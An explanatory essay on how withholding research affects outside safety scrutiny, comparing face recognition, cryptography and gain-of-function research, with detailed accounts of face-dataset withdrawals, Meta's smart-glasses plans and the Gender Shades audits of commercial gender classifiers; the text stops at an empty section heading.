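# What happens to safety scrutiny when a capability area stops being published: face recognition compared with cryptography and gain-of-function research

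## What publication lets outsiders check

Researchers publish their work partly so that outsiders, people who had no part in it, can check it. Publication here means making work open to outsiders in any form, whether as papers, data, working systems, test results or records of use. Withholding means keeping any of these from outsiders, whether by choice, by contract, under a law or at a government's request. When companies and agencies take over a line of research that universities used to publish, outsiders lose some ways to check it and keep others. Which ones they keep matters for safety, because if outsiders cannot see a mistake, only insiders can correct it.

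Face recognition, cryptography and gain-of-function research on pathogens have all seen some withholding, and an outsider hunting for errors needs something different in each.

### Faces, ciphers and pathogens

A face recognition system turns photos into lists of numbers and compares the lists. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a survey by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, describes the steps. Software finds the face in the picture, crops it and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network (a program that developers tune on example photos) converts the small image into a list of numbers called a template. A well-trained network produces similar templates for two photos of the same person, even when the lighting or expression differs, and dissimilar templates for photos of different people. A short piece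 of code then calculates a similarity score from how close two templates are, for instance by treating each as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measuring the angle between them.

The system reports a match when a pair of photos scores above a threshold that somebody has chosen. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the trade-off in choosing it. If the threshold on a phone is too low, a stranger can unlock it, and if it is too high, the owner struggles to get in. The first error is a false match, in which the system reports that photos of two different people show the same person. The second is a missed match. To measure both, NIST runs millions of comparisons on real images using software that companies submit, then separates the scores of same-person pairs from those of different-person pairs. At a threshold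 *t*, the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score above *t*, and the missed match rate is the share of same-person pairs that do not. Raising *t* reduces false matches and increases missed ones.

Raw scores are much less useful to an outsider than these error rates. Every developer has its own scale, and the National Academies mention scales running from 0 to 1, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3. The scores are also not probabilities, so an officer who reads 0.9 as "90 per cent sure" is mistaken. Error rates can be compared between products, and anyone with the software and enough labelled photos can calculate them without knowing how the software computes its scores.

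Searching for a face in a gallery, the stored set of faces, is harder than checking it against a single photo. NIST's explainer gives one false match in 10,000 attempts as a plausible setting for a phone. If a search simply repeated that comparison for every face in a gallery of a million, it would produce about 100 false matches. Real search software is more complicated, but a larger gallery still creates more chances for error, so operators who want few false matches need a stricter threshold for how similar two faces must be. Criminal investigators usually set no threshold. The system returns the most similar faces in order, even if the person isn't in the gallery, and an officer judges between them. Accuracy then depends on the officer as well as the software, so testing the software alone can't reveal all the errors.

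A cipher is an algorithm that scrambles data so that only holders of a key can read it. A simple cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key. There are only 25 useful keys, so an eavesdropper who knows the method can try them all in a few minutes. Modern keys are strings of bits, each a 0 or a 1. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so every extra bit doubles the work of guessing. The difficulty of an attack depends on the effective key length, which is the number of bits an attacker must guess in practice. If a flaw or a deliberate weakening lets an attacker predict 20 bits of a 60-bit key, 40 remain and the search shrinks about a millionfold. The product still scrambles and unscrambles messages correctly, so a black-box test, which feeds a system inputs and records outputs without seeing how it works, can miss the weakness completely,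 even though this kind of test can measure a face matcher rather well.

Gain-of-function research is a looser term. In the broad sense, which the American Society for Microbiology's *Expert Roundtable* (2023) describes, it covers almost any experiment that modifies an infectious agent so that it can do more than before. Much of this is routine. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), a workshop summary, gives the example of virus strains that yield more vaccine. Policy is concerned with a small dangerous subset, and the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines it by outcome. Research falls within the definition if it could have significant negative consequences for society and if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving any of these:

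- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible;
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

The classification doesn't require researchers to intend the result. This seems right, because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* points out, experiments can raise virulence or transmissibility when the researchers meant to do neither. But it means the classification depends on a forecast of what the experiment will produce. An outsider who wants to dispute that forecast before the risk is taken needs to see the experiment's plan, because the paper comes out afterward.

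### Five things that can close separately

Outsiders can lose access to methods, data, the working system, test results, or records of use and accidents, and they can lose one without losing the rest. Face recognition developers, for example, generally treat their way of comparing templates as a trade secret, according to the National Academies. They still submit finished software to NIST, which reports the error rates.

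Face recognition methods can stay public after the data is withdrawn. ArcFace, a 2019 technique, has a public paper and a well-maintained public code repository. Over the same years, several photo collections that researchers had gathered from the web disappeared because of privacy and ethics concerns. They included Diversity in Faces, a collection meant to support fairer face analysis. The people in the photos had good reason to object, but the removals also left outsiders with one less way to check face recognition systems.

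Outsiders also need access to a working system to test it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but initially withheld the trained weights of the larger versions, which are the numbers needed to run them. Until OpenAI released those weights, readers of the announcement could study the idea but could not test OpenAI's larger models. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the dispute that followed, in which two master's students built and released their own version to show that partial publication was futile.

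Test results can stay private even when a product is on sale. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that developers of proprietary AI systems mostly evaluated them in-house and disclosed methods and outcomes selectively. Records of use and accidents may also stay private. A US Government policy now requires research institutions to report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work they do with non-federal money, but the government will treat those reports as proprietary business information "as appropriate". The same laboratories can still publish papers in journals, and the policy only invites journal editors to consider stricter review.

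### Testing, finding errors, answering for them

Every case of withholding raises the same questions about who can still test the capability, how its errors come to light, and who can be held accountable for them.

What an external audit, a test of a system by people who neither built it nor operate it, can find depends heavily on the auditors' access. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds. Black-box access allows only queries and answers. White-box access opens the system's internals, and grey-box access opens some of them. "Outside-the-box" access adds training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own findings. They argue that black-box tests miss rare failures, because nobody can try every input, and cannot separate a system from the filters its developer has added. A developer who knows the test can also tune the outputs on the test cases without fixing the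 underlying fault.

Black-box tests are still useful, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends them as the minimum for an informative audit. They yield evidence about the specific system, an auditor can repeat them cheaply, and they work whatever is inside. Both papers can be right, as the face matcher and the cipher show. Queries can reveal a lot about a face matcher when an outsider knows the true answer for every input, as with labelled photos, but they reveal little about a cipher whose fault leaves its ordinary output looking normal. Auditing the whole setting, including the officer, the gallery and the rules of use, is harder than either. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data auditors can get, concludes that third parties rarely obtain the broad access such an audit needs.

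Errors also come to light without audits. A rival may fail to reproduce a result, an employee may disclose a problem, a laboratory worker may fall ill, or a defendant's lawyer may ask how the police identified their client. An audit can find a high false match rate before it harms anyone, whereas a lawsuit can begin only after someone has been harmed.

Accountability also requires a responsible party, evidence against it, and somebody with the power to act on that evidence. Shevlane and Dafoe remark that openness gives outsiders some view of the projects under way inside laboratories, and that holding laboratories to account would be impossible without it. But a funder can hold institutions to account without public openness. Under the 2026 American policy, institutions certify their funding applications under penalty of law and can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years, though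 the public does not see the underlying reports. The funder itself may not be accountable to anyone. Conversely, error rates can be published without anyone having a duty to act on them.

### The argument for openness

The classic argument comes from military codes. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for a sound cipher. The one now named after him is that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Every user of a cipher shares the same method, so the method will eventually leak, and replacing it everywhere is slow and expensive, while changing a key is quick. The letter-shifting cipher fails Kerckhoffs's test because its only real protection is that the enemy hasn't thought of it.

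The principle concerns what designers should assume and doesn't oblige them to publish. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) make the case for publishing in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, drawing on the experience of computer security. They concede that hiding a well-built design can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on concealment because it gives designers a false sense of security and shuts out people who would have found the flaws. Over several decades, the field has therefore come to invite attacks through prizes for reported bugs, academic papers devoted to ways of breaking systems, and public contests for new ciphers in which every entrant must disclose the full design. Companies then use the winning ciphers in products whose other workings they keep secret, so being open about one component need not mean being open about everything.

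The full version of *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* describes how organisations released supposedly anonymous datasets, including Netflix viewing histories, believing that removing names protected the people in them. Specialists had privately voiced doubts for years, but practice changed only after researchers identified individuals from the published data. Publication let outsiders show that the protection had failed, but by then the organisations could not take the data back.

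This evidence is mostly the testimony of a profession. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that much of the tradition is passed on through folklore and institutional memory, with few written records, and they don't compare the number of flaws in open designs with the number in hidden ones. They also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people actually study it and developers fix the flaws this uncovers. Security researchers also withhold flaws temporarily, usually telling the maker privately and publishing after a delay.

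### The argument for withholding

Shevlane and Dafoe observe that one publication can help both the people who want to misuse a technology and the people trying to stop them, so they ask which side gains more. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they are able to use it. The greatest danger comes from people skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. How much defenders gain depends on whether they already knew what was published, whether a remedy exists, and how hard it is to get the remedy to everyone who needs it.

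How much publication helps defenders compared with attackers varies a great deal between fields. Publishing flaws works well in software because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Publishing works less well for door locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. Some viruses have no vaccine, so instructions for making a new virus may help an attacker long before they help a doctor. Uranium enrichment is the extreme case, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone design a bunker to withstand a nuclear attack.

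Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Many AI misuses exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which can't be fixed by sending out a patch. They also argue that researchers should ask what the whole field ought to decide, rather than excuse publication on the grounds that somebody else would publish soon anyway.

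This is a good argument about deliberate misuse, but it supports secrecy less broadly than people who cite it may want. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside unsafe defects and careless use in their main analysis, though an appendix suggests the framework might extend to them. A false match by a police system is a defect, so the main analysis does not cover it. They also leave out other benefits of openness, such as civilian control of science. The argument applies more strongly to some of the five things an organisation can withhold than to others. A method for making a virus more transmissible could directly help an attacker, while a count of needle-stick injuries in the laboratory that made it could hardly help one. Test results fall somewhere in between, since a table of average error rates is harmless but a list of disguises that defeat a border camera is not.

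Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company is withholding research to be responsible or for commercial reasons. The Partnership on AI, which brings companies and researchers together to agree on good practice, lists partial, staged and delayed release as alternatives to publishing everything or nothing. It says one way these schemes could go wrong is that a company might justify a restrictive policy as responsible publication when the real purpose is to protect its intellectual property.

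### Errors that never enter the count

Counting known errors in open and secret work is not a reliable way to settle the dispute, because errors in secret work are counted only if they surface. Suppose an open laboratory makes 20 serious errors in a decade and outsiders learn of 15, while a closed one makes 60 and outsiders learn of 6. The closed laboratory looks more than twice as safe, although it makes three times as many errors. Outsiders see roughly *N* × *p*, where *N* is the true number of errors and *p* is the chance that any one of them surfaces. Withholding publication lowers *p* and may raise or lower *N*, and outsiders usually can't tell the two effects apart. Even in fields that publish freely, *p* can be low for some kinds of error. The American Society for Microbiology, for example, wants anonymous reporting and less punitive responses to laboratory accidents because present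 systems gather too little data on them.

The errors in secret work that become public are an unrepresentative sample. They tend to be the ones that harmed someone able to sue, angered an employee enough to talk, or were recorded in an archive that later opened. Secret projects that went well leave little to write about, so someone who reads only these stories could easily conclude that secrecy causes disasters. The benefits of withholding research are even harder to see, because they are attacks that never happened. Governments also choose to keep secret the work they think is most dangerous or most useful, and that work might go wrong more often, or with worse consequences, whether or not it was published.

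Better evidence comes from material that stayed secret for years and then reached outsiders whole, such as a complete cipher design, because they can look for every flaw in it instead of seeing only the one that leaked. But someone chose to release that material or stole it, so the designs that are still secret may be better or worse.

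## How face recognition research became less public, 2014 to 2026

Companies and universities kept publishing face recognition methods from 2014 to 2026, and in 2021 researchers released the largest public set of training photos up to that time. Outsiders mainly lost access to data, along with some products they might have tested. Companies kept their own training photos private from the start, and in 2019 and 2020 Microsoft and several universities took down public collections of photos of people who had mostly never agreed to be included.

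### Published methods, private photos

*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described in detail a Facebook system that could tell whether two photos showed the same person almost as reliably as people can. The software finds 67 landmarks on a face, fits them to a generic three-dimensional head and uses the fit to turn the face towards the camera. A nine-layer neural network with more than 120 million adjustable numbers then converts the straightened picture into a template. The researchers trained the network to identify the person in each photo from among 4,030 people. They then used the output of an earlier layer as the template instead of the network's final guess, and this also worked for faces the network had never seen.

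Taigman and colleagues trained the network on 4.4 million photos from Facebook, with 800 to 1,200 of each person, and tested how the number of photos affected its accuracy. The network misnamed 8.7 per cent of the faces in a test set when trained on all the photos, and 20.7 per cent when trained on a tenth of them. The researchers concluded that even more photos would help. A reader who copied the published design but had only a few hundred thousand photos would therefore have built a much worse system.

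The researchers compared DeepFace with its rivals on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection from 2007 of 13,233 news photos of 5,749 people. In the standard test, a system judges whether each of 6,000 pairs of photos shows one person or two. The best version of DeepFace was correct 97.35 per cent of the time, against 97.53 per cent for people.

Google's researchers overtook both figures a year later. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network on three photos at a time: an anchor *a*, another photo *p* of the same person, and a photo *n* of somebody else. If *f* turns a photo into a template, training pushes the network to satisfy

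‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² + α < ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖²

for every such triplet. In words, the anchor must lie closer to the photo of the same person than to the photo of the stranger, by a margin α that the researchers set at 0.2. Most triplets satisfy this easily and teach the network nothing, so the researchers looked for strangers who resembled the anchor. They avoided the closest lookalikes early in training, because those could make the network give every face the same template.

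Most of the FaceNet experiments used between 100 million and 200 million face images of about 8 million people. FaceNet scored 99.63 per cent on LFW, or about 22 mistakes in 6,000 pairs, compared with about 159 for DeepFace.

University researchers could read all this but had no comparable collection of photos. *Unconstrained Face Verification using Deep CNN Features* (2015), an academic paper, describes the training sets of both systems as "private". Its own network was trained on a public collection of fewer than 500,000 images.

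The private photos also made the companies' claims harder to check. Taigman and colleagues reported that nobody in their training set also appeared in LFW, since any overlap would have made the test too easy. They had compared the name labels in the two collections. Without the Facebook photos, outsiders couldn't repeat that comparison or count how many women, or how many people with dark skin, were in the training set.

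LFW had become too small to measure low rates of false matches. Half its 6,000 pairs show different people, so a system with a false match rate of one in 10,000 would usually complete the test without a false match, even though that rate is far too high for searching a large gallery. Google had a test large enough to measure such rates. Schroff and colleagues set aside about a million photos, split them into five parts and made up to 10 billion comparisons within each part. But those photos were as private as the training set they resembled, so nobody outside Google could reproduce the published results.

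### Public collections built to catch up

Researchers outside the big companies responded by collecting faces from search engines, photo-sharing sites and cameras in public places. Adam Harvey's *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"* (2021) attributes this to company secrecy. Google reportedly had more than 200 million images and Facebook more than 500 million, but outside researchers could not use them. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since LFW had made the practice respectable years before DeepFace, and one of the largest new collections came from a company.

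At Microsoft, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set other researchers the task of recognising a million celebrities. Their paper, *MS-Celeb-1M*, released 10 million training images of about 100,000 people, which they believed was the largest public set in the world. For the other 900,000 people, Microsoft supplied only names, which other researchers could use to find more photos, as Harvey explains in *Microsoft Celeb* (2021). One group linked to SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company, used the list to collect about 7 million images of another 285,000 people.

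The University of Washington's MegaFace collection was more directly useful for external audits. In *The MegaFace Benchmark*, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2016) tested how well algorithms could pick out a face as the number of strangers in the gallery rose from ten to a million. The photos, a baseline program and the scoring scripts were public, so a buyer could compare products on searches of large galleries, about which LFW gave little information. According to Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021), the collection contained 4.75 million faces of 672,057 people, taken from the albums of 48,383 Flickr users.

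Duke University's Duke MTMC, also from 2016, was a video dataset for tracking people from one camera to the next. Eight cameras on campus recorded more than 14 hours of footage of about 2,000 students walking between classes. It was designed for recognising whole people rather than just their faces, but surveillance companies wanted it for much the same reasons they wanted face datasets.

### Harvey's investigation and the withdrawals

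Harvey traced who had used these collections. For each one, he read the research papers that cited it, sometimes thousands, to decide whether the researchers must have downloaded the images. He left out papers that only mentioned the collection in passing or used a network others had trained on it. He then mapped the remaining papers by the institutions their authors listed.

More than twice as many citations of Duke MTMC came from China as from the United States. Its users included China's National University of Defense Technology and two companies, SenseTime and SenseNets, that had supplied technology for monitoring Uighur Muslims. The military university had also used images from MS-Celeb-1M in work with researchers affiliated with Microsoft's Asian laboratory.

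Many of the "celebrities" in Microsoft's collection were people with an ordinary professional presence online. Harvey found 798 journalists by searching the biographies for the word "journalist". The collection had 107 photos of the security writer Bruce Schneier, and other critics of surveillance were on the list. The Flickr users in MegaFace had at least chosen to share their photos, but 69 per cent of the photos carried licences that barred commercial use. Every photo's licence required a credit to the photographer, which MegaFace did not give.

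Harvey could trace only users who published. A company that downloaded MS-Celeb-1M, trained a product on it and wrote no paper would not appear on his maps, so the maps show the minimum level of use and probably over-represent universities. MegaFace's users are better documented because Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter, used a public records request to obtain the list of people who had asked for the data. The list included the Turkish police, the Danish national police, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the founder of Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces. Public records law applied to the list because a state university held it, but would not have applied to Microsoft's download records.

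The withdrawals followed quickly. Harvey worked with the *Financial Times*, which reported on the collections in April 2019, and Microsoft closed the MS-Celeb-1M website that spring. The researcher responsible for Duke MTMC also shut its website, and apologised to the students for breaching the university's ethics standards. Stanford University stopped distributing Brainwash, a set of images from a San Francisco café's live camera, but did not apologise. The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, saying that the challenge was over and that the platform would be too burdensome to maintain.

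### Copies that stayed in use

Closing the MS-Celeb-1M website didn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. By 10 June 2019, according to Harvey, copies on a file-sharing network had spread to at least nine countries. In October that year, a face recognition competition organised by Imperial College London and a Chinese partner offered entrants a 25-gigabyte download of faces cropped from the collection. In November, Microsoft researchers posted a paper that used the collection to train software for reading facial movements, and they released a smaller version of the collection.

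Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited LFW, MS-Celeb-1M or Duke MTMC to see how people had used the images after release. They found that harm could arise later from several sources, including derived datasets and models, unclear licences, and poor data management. A use that seemed harmless at release could also become troubling as technology and society changed. They recommended sharing responsibility throughout a dataset's life instead of leaving it to the creator at release.

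Derived datasets were very common. Narayanan, in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, counts at least 20 that incorporate and extend LFW. Faces from the withdrawn collections stayed in circulation through derivatives with other names. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, drawing on press coverage of the study, describes researchers adding masks to faces from withdrawn collections so that recognition software could handle mask-wearing during the pandemic. It reports that hundreds of papers were based on such data.

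Like Harvey's, this evidence leaves out unpublished use, because a study of published papers can't count it. It is still strong evidence that withdrawing datasets did not take existing copies out of use. The literature was also slow to reflect the withdrawals. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) still describes MegaFace as publicly available, more than six years after the University of Washington stopped distributing it.

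Developers who ignore the withdrawals can keep training on leftover copies of the original datasets, while auditors who respect them have to give up the derived collections too. Some of those collections were meant for studying demographic differences, or gaps in error rates between groups defined by race, sex or age. Racial Faces in the Wild sorted people from MS-Celeb-1M into four racial groups of 3,000 each, and DiveFace drew on MegaFace for a similar purpose. Auditors can instead recruit people who agree to take part, but that is slower and more expensive than collecting photos from the web. The racial labels were also dubious, since commercial software had inferred those in Racial Faces in the Wild from the photos.

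### Products withdrawn and held back

Companies also kept some working systems off the market. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had declined to sell face recognition to an American agency because the software was not accurate enough. Harvey thought this showed how badly Microsoft needed more varied training photos. Refusing a sale because of a known fault is what a responsible developer should do. The public knew about the decision because Smith chose to talk about it.

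In 2021 Facebook ended a much larger product, the face recognition tool on its social network. Two years earlier, according to Gizmodo's *Concerns Over Meta's Smart Glasses Have Reached the U.S. Senate* (2026), the company had agreed to obtain users' "affirmative express consent" before scanning their faces, as part of a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Ending the tool protected people from wrong identifications and from correct but unwelcome ones. It also left outsiders with no product to test. But a company can close a product without giving up the research behind it, and Facebook, now called Meta, later returned to face recognition.

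In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, perhaps within the year. Wearers could then identify people around them and receive information about them. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, asked federal and state authorities to stop the plan. In March three senators demanded details from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, while accepting that the technology might help blind people (Senator Markey's office, *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology*, 2026). Their letter cites Meta's November 2021 statement on face recognition.

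In June, *WIRED* examined the phone app for Meta's smart glasses and found code for an unreleased face recognition feature called NameTag. According to *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026), the magazine found that core components had been in the app since as early as January, although the feature did not appear to be switched on. Meta said it was still only exploring the technology. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the app was on 50 million phones. Meta removed the code within days, which *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026) credits to the public reaction.

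Outsiders examined software that the company had put on their phones and learned that the feature existed and roughly how far along it was, even though the company had announced nothing. But they had found only dormant code, and measuring how often the feature would confuse two strangers requires running the finished system on labelled photos.

The dispute continued into the autumn. In September two parents and their children, in Illinois and California, sued Meta over the software. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* (2026) still described it as unreleased. At the end of October senators asked Meta how it was reducing "serious" privacy risks from the glasses, as Dent reported in *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026).

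### What researchers still published

Plenty of face recognition work besides ArcFace remained open during this period. In 2021 Zhu, Huang and colleagues released *WebFace260M*, a collection they hoped would "close the data gap between academia and industry". They compiled a list of 4 million names, downloaded 260 million faces from the internet and automatically removed the bad data, which left 42 million faces of 2 million people.

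With WebFace260M, researchers again had a public way to test at large scale, about a year after MegaFace closed. The collection has 26 times as many images as MS-Celeb-1M. In its raw form it is also larger than the set used in most FaceNet experiments, though the cleaned version covers only a quarter as many people as that set. Zhu and colleagues added a test that limits how long software may take, since a slow system is of little use at a border gate. An extended version of *WebFace260M* (2022) includes tests on masked faces and on what it calls "unbiased" recognition.

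It also revived the objection to MS-Celeb-1M, since its creators had also started from a list of names and taken the faces from the web. The 2019 scandal led several institutions to withdraw their collections, but researchers evidently kept making them this way.

Published research also continued to be used in surveillance products. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and Owens (2023) traced three decades of computer vision papers to the patents that cite them, more than 40,000 documents in all. They found that the number of papers with later surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and that computer vision research had contributed to more than 11,000 such patents. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the version published in *Nature* in 2025 covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. In a random sample of 100, according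 to Nature Asia, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people. The language often hid this, for instance by calling people "objects".

The study is good evidence that surveillance work had not simply disappeared into companies, since public papers and patents documented much of it. But computer vision covers far more than faces, and because the field grew enormously over those decades, a fivefold rise doesn't show that researchers became more interested in surveillance. The study also can't measure how much of the work was secret, because a trade secret produces neither a paper nor a patent. A patent describes an invention but doesn't give outsiders the finished product, its error rates or a list of the agencies using it.

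### Commercial secrecy and privacy

Withholding affected all five things outsiders need, though very unevenly: methods, data, working systems, test results and records of use. Methods were affected least, and strong ones are still public. Access to data shrank most, first because companies kept their datasets private and then because public datasets were withdrawn. Some working systems left the market or never reached it. Test results often stayed public, but outsiders could not reproduce them, as with Google's results on a million private photos. Records of use were hardly ever public, and the MegaFace list came out only because a reporter filed a public records request.

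It's difficult to tell from what a company withholds whether its motive is privacy or commercial advantage. Facebook could not decently have published 4.4 million labelled photos from its users' albums, and keeping them private also preserved its lead over competitors. Whether an organisation stops using the data itself is more revealing. Facebook and Google withheld their photos while building systems with them, so privacy can't be the whole explanation. Duke's apology makes clear that its reason was privacy. Microsoft is a mixed case, because it closed the MS-Celeb-1M website after the criticism, but some of its researchers were using the images again within months. MegaFace fits neither category if the University of Washington is right that it closed because of the burden of upkeep.

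Photos withheld for privacy and methods withheld for commercial advantage need different remedies. A trusted tester such as NIST can keep the photos private and publish only the error rates. The same arrangement can keep a company's methods secret, but the company still has to be willing, or obliged, to hand over its software.

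## Gender Shades and other audits of commercial face analysis

A company can keep the workings of its face software secret and still sell access to it over the internet. A customer's program sends the company a photo and receives a label or a score. Before suppliers began to vet their customers, an outsider could open an account, send in photos with known answers and count the mistakes. In 2017 and 2018, researchers and campaigners tested products from five companies this way and found faults that the companies had not disclosed.

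The best-known audit grew out of an art installation that Joy Buolamwini was building as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The installation let people move coloured patterns on a wall by moving their heads. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the commercial face-tracking software worked so unreliably on darker-skinned people that a lighter-skinned team member had to demonstrate it. Buolamwini, who is black, then submitted photos of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face in them, and the others consistently got her gender wrong.

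### Testing with parliamentarians' photos

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how accurately commercial products labelled faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru chose this task because a test with two possible answers is easy to score. Existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned women. In one from the US government, 79.6 per cent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women, so a product could mislabel all of those women and still score about 95 per cent.

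Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the portraits were on government websites under permissive licences. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". They used skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones. The sex labels were based on names, titles and appearance, so they record how others perceive a person.

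In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. None of the three companies said what photos it had trained its software on or reported accuracy on existing tests of gender classification. The table gives the percentage of each group whose gender the software labelled wrongly.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
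|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the first column might have thought all three products were usable. Splitting the results by sex alone or skin type alone would also have understated the problem, because most of the errors involved women with darker skin. For women with the darkest skin type, two of the products were wrong more than 46 per cent of the time, which is little better than guessing.

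Poor photos could have produced the same pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Skin type also nearly coincided with continent, as 97 per cent of the Europeans were lighter and 86 per cent of the Africans were darker. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African parliament, whose portraits were consistent and whose members had a wide range of skin types. The products mislabelled between 24 and 36 per cent of the darker women there and none of the lighter women. This is good evidence that photo quality was not the whole explanation, though the comparison included only about 27 lighter women.

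The audit couldn't establish why the software failed. Darker skin might itself have caused the errors, or the training photos might have included too few people with certain face shapes or ways of presenting their gender. An outsider would have needed the training data to separate these explanations.

### What the companies did next

Buolamwini and Gebru reported their findings to the companies much as security researchers report a software flaw. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three a version of the paper that named no companies. A *New York Times* article made the names public on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the work at a conference two weeks later. By then IBM had updated its product, and she reported the new version's results alongside the original ones.

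Gender Shades named several competitors at once by design, because anonymous results put little public pressure on suppliers and an audit of a single company gives its rivals no reason to react. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

On 21 August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji ran the same portraits through the new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The follow-up also covered two companies that the first audit had not tested. Amazon mislabelled 31.37 per cent of the darker-skinned women and Kairos, a small American firm, mislabelled 22.50 per cent,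 while neither mislabelled any of the lighter-skinned men.

These figures may slightly overstate how well the products worked. They exclude photos in which a product found no face at all, one of the failures that had prompted Buolamwini's investigation. The researchers had not given the photo set to any company, but the 2018 paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild it, and IBM did. A company could therefore have tuned its software to those particular faces without improving it much for anyone else.

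IBM's reported error rate depended heavily on its scoring rule. The company reported 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its rebuilt set, while the follow-up audit found 16.97 per cent. IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident, so its figure applies only to customers who discard the rest. The auditors counted every answer, taking whichever label had the higher score.

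### Whether naming caused the improvement

Amazon and Kairos are a poor control group for measuring the effect of publicly naming companies. The named companies were not chosen at random, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photos in 2017. It is therefore impossible to tell from their August 2018 scores whether they had improved as quickly as the others from a much worse start or had not improved at all.

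Ruchir Puri, a senior IBM engineer, told MIT Media Lab that the company's new model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although IBM had used her benchmark and addressed the questions she raised. He said IBM had been working on the model for "roughly eight to nine months", which puts the start in the middle of 2017, well before the auditors' December message.

There is some evidence on the other side. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. Kairos's product still failed on more than a fifth of darker-skinned women six months after the results came out, even though the company's founder had responded publicly to the audit and evidently took it seriously. Knowing about the problem was not enough to fix it quickly, at least for a small firm. Darker-skinned women gained the most, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the products already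 made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men and had little room to improve there.

The audit probably led companies that were already working on accuracy to fix the problem sooner, though the evidence is too weak to give naming them all the credit. It certainly let outsiders see that the fix had happened. A stronger study would have tested all five companies in 2017 and chosen at random which ones to name.

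### Amazon's objections

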